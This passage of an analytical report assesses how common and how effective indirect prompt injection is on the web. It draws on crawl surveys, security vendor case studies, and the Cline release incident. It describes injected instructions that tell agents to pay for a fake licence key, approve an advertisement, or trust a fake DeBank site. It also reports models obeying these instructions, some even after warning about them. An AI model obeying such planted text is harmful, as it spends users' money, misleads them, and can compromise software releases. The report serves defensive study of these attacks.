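| Purpose | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system's output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect content or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
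| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The most common text (3,504 copies) is an instruction to return random numbers, which fits almost no user task. Promotional texts fit better because a search assistant has to choose what to recommend anyway. Many of the texts are also old. Of the affected Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

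In their summarising test of 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues used 100 different texts from this collection. Errors are runs in which the model produced no usable summary, mostly because the page was too long for it.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

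Models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%), and three small models accounted for 50 of the 81. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed it in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

Runs that failed with errors explain little of plain text's advantage over HTML. Excluding them would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The 3.9% for plain text may even understate the attack success rate among texts that reached the model, because extraction removes comments and headers, so some of the 100 texts probably never reached it as plain text.

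Fogel and Lisichkin's prediction therefore holds up well for web pages and summaries. Success rates on PIArena were far higher, perhaps partly because its injected tasks fit their documents, but PIArena also used short passages and different models. Khodayari and colleagues report success by model and page format, not by purpose, so their results don't show whether the promotional texts did better than the random numbers.

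### Google's scan and the 32% rise

In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for well-known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches, and had people check the results. Many of the injections were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others asked AI tools to include useful context in their summaries, promoted a business, or tried to keep AI agents away. One tried to deter agents by sending them to a page that never finishes loading.

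Google classified attempts at data theft and destruction as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and the example it published was a site author's experiment. It considered a command to delete the user's files unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Even if the cases were independent, the first scan would need about 90 of them before chance became an unlikely explanation. They probably aren't independent, because a single site can add hundreds of copies of one text. The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from only 285 hosts. The 32% rise is evidence of growing interest, but it doesn't measure growth in successful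 attacks.

### What phrase searches miss

A search for stock phrases finds the least disguised injections. It would miss the stranger's request in the email example, which contains no such phrase. Google's method may also exclude disguised injections that do contain one, because Gemini considered whether each match was part of the page's narrative or suspiciously out of place.

The search method also affects the findings about technique. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the texts try to override the model's task and that 54 templates cover 95% of them. But the phrases they searched for were mostly override commands and close variations, so a high share of overrides was almost guaranteed. They describe their count as a lower bound on explicit injections, and it can't be used to estimate how common subtle ones are.

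Phrase searches also produce false alarms. More than half of the Common Crawl matches that Khodayari and colleagues checked were not injections, and many false matches come from articles and tutorials about prompt injection. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. None of these surveys cover private email or company documents, where an injection could reach more valuable data. A site can also show the injected text only to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else.

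### Cases chosen by security vendors

Security companies tend to publish a few striking cases instead of a representative sample. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that the vendor Forcepoint found through four stock phrases, also in April 2026. The attackers' goals include a $5,000 payment, a donation, the theft of a secret key and the deletion of files. Four of the injected texts were in HTML comments, four were in hidden page elements, one was in metadata and one was visible. A simple extractor would probably drop the comments and metadata, so about half of the ten would never reach a model that reads plain text.

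Sewani considers the payment text ready to use in an attack because it specifies the amount and every step. The text is clear, but its task fit is poor because hardly any user task involves sending $5,000 to a stranger. Other cases may be puzzles or jokes rather than attacks. The text about the secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, and another comment is labelled "AI funnies".

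Sewani reports no tests and no victims, although Forcepoint elsewhere calls the ten cases "working attacks". Sewani infers from the shared templates that organised tools produced them. Copying is a simpler explanation for at least some of the repetition, because the text about random numbers appeared on 373 hosts in Khodayari and colleagues' data. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

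*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, describes a more purposeful attempt. A page advertising fake military glasses contained 24 injections, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. The task fit is close, because approval is one of the answers the reviewer is supposed to give. The format is much less convincing, since an ordinary advertisement has no reason to contain hidden text in several languages and encodings claiming that a compliance team has already approved it.

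The 24 versions could get past a filter that misses just one of them, but they also give a reviewer more chances to notice the fraud. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer. It ranks injections by what the attacker wanted because it usually can't see whether they worked, so a "critical" rating doesn't indicate how likely an injection is to succeed.

### Two scams tested on 26 models

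The closest thing to a field test is Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from mid-2026. Zscaler, another security vendor, found two scams on live websites and tested them on its own agent, using 26 models.

The first site posed as documentation for a fake Python library. The scammer used its metadata and a block of off-screen text to tell AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The injection fits the task well, because a developer's agent would look for a fix in the documentation, and some software does require a paid key. The format is also ordinary, since websites commonly list prices in the same kind of metadata. As for placement, an extractor might drop the metadata but would normally keep the off-screen text. An agent first has to reach the site, which Zscaler found among the top results in a search for the library's documentation.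 Few people would search for a library that doesn't exist, but the scammer had also set up ten GitHub repositories that linked to this and similar sites.

Zscaler gave its agent a browser and a payment tool that used no real money and had no spending limit. The four models that paid were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most vulnerable model in the Gray Swan competition.

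The page and the agent's setup were the same for every model, so a well-fitting instruction isn't enough by itself. It's less clear why the other 22 models didn't pay. They could have recognised a scam, ignored the hidden text or failed to use the payment tool. Zscaler also reports one result per model without the number of runs, so four in 26 is the share of models that paid rather than an attack success rate. If Zscaler ran each model once, a model that pays 30% of the time would have a 70% chance of appearing safe.

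The hidden text may not have caused the payments. The visible text included a request for human visitors to buy the same key, so an agent could have fallen for the scam without reading the hidden text. Running the agent on a copy of the page without the hidden text would test this, but Zscaler doesn't report doing so.

There is no sign that the scam worked outside the laboratory. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small sum the site requested. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that he suspects the scammer set a low price to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. That is plausible, but testing an agent without a spending limit can't show whether he is right.

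The second site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text near the bottom of the page told models to treat the site as the official one and to rank it first. Zscaler gave the agent web addresses and the text of the pages, then asked which addresses were trustworthy for DeBank. The result depended on what else the agent received.

| Other material supplied | Models that trusted the fake site |
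|---|---|
| The genuine DeBank site | None of 26 |
| Other web pages, but not the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| Nothing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The injection fits the task almost perfectly because it answers the exact question the user asked, so it can mislead a model without requiring any unusual action. Its format is only partly convincing. The metadata looks like that of a real software product and names the genuine company as publisher, but the hidden text begins with a stock command to ignore earlier directions. Its position near the end of the page should help the attacker slightly, if the results from controlled tests carry over.

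Zscaler concludes that an agent judges a fake site better when it has a genuine site for comparison. This is plausible because the genuine site gives the model evidence against the fake site's claim. However, the number of models misled fell only from one in 26 to none, which could easily be chance. Neither of the two misled models failed in both of the harder conditions, which also suggests that their errors may not be stable.

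### The Cline release

One incident in a deployed product did cause harm, and it probably began with an injected instruction. Cline is a coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent to sort issue reports on GitHub. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Khan (2026) reports that from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could have used a prompt injection against this agent to take over Cline's official releases. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February.

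On 17 February, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It stayed available for about eight hours and silently installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

Almost every condition favoured the attacker. The agent's job was to read new issues, so an instruction in an issue's title was very likely to reach it. Issues also normally ask for something to be done, so an injected request fits in among them. Most importantly, the agent could run commands and edit files, although sorting issues hardly requires either. It also shared a cache with the jobs that published Cline and held the publishing credentials. With narrower permissions or a separate cache, the same injection could have misled the agent without reaching the releases.

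The injection probably led to the release, but this has not been fully established. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested the injection only on a copy of the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the release to an unknown person who exploited the same flaw, while a report listed in the database calls the route through the cache "suspected". These accounts don't give a success rate, but an attacker who can keep opening issues may not need a high one.
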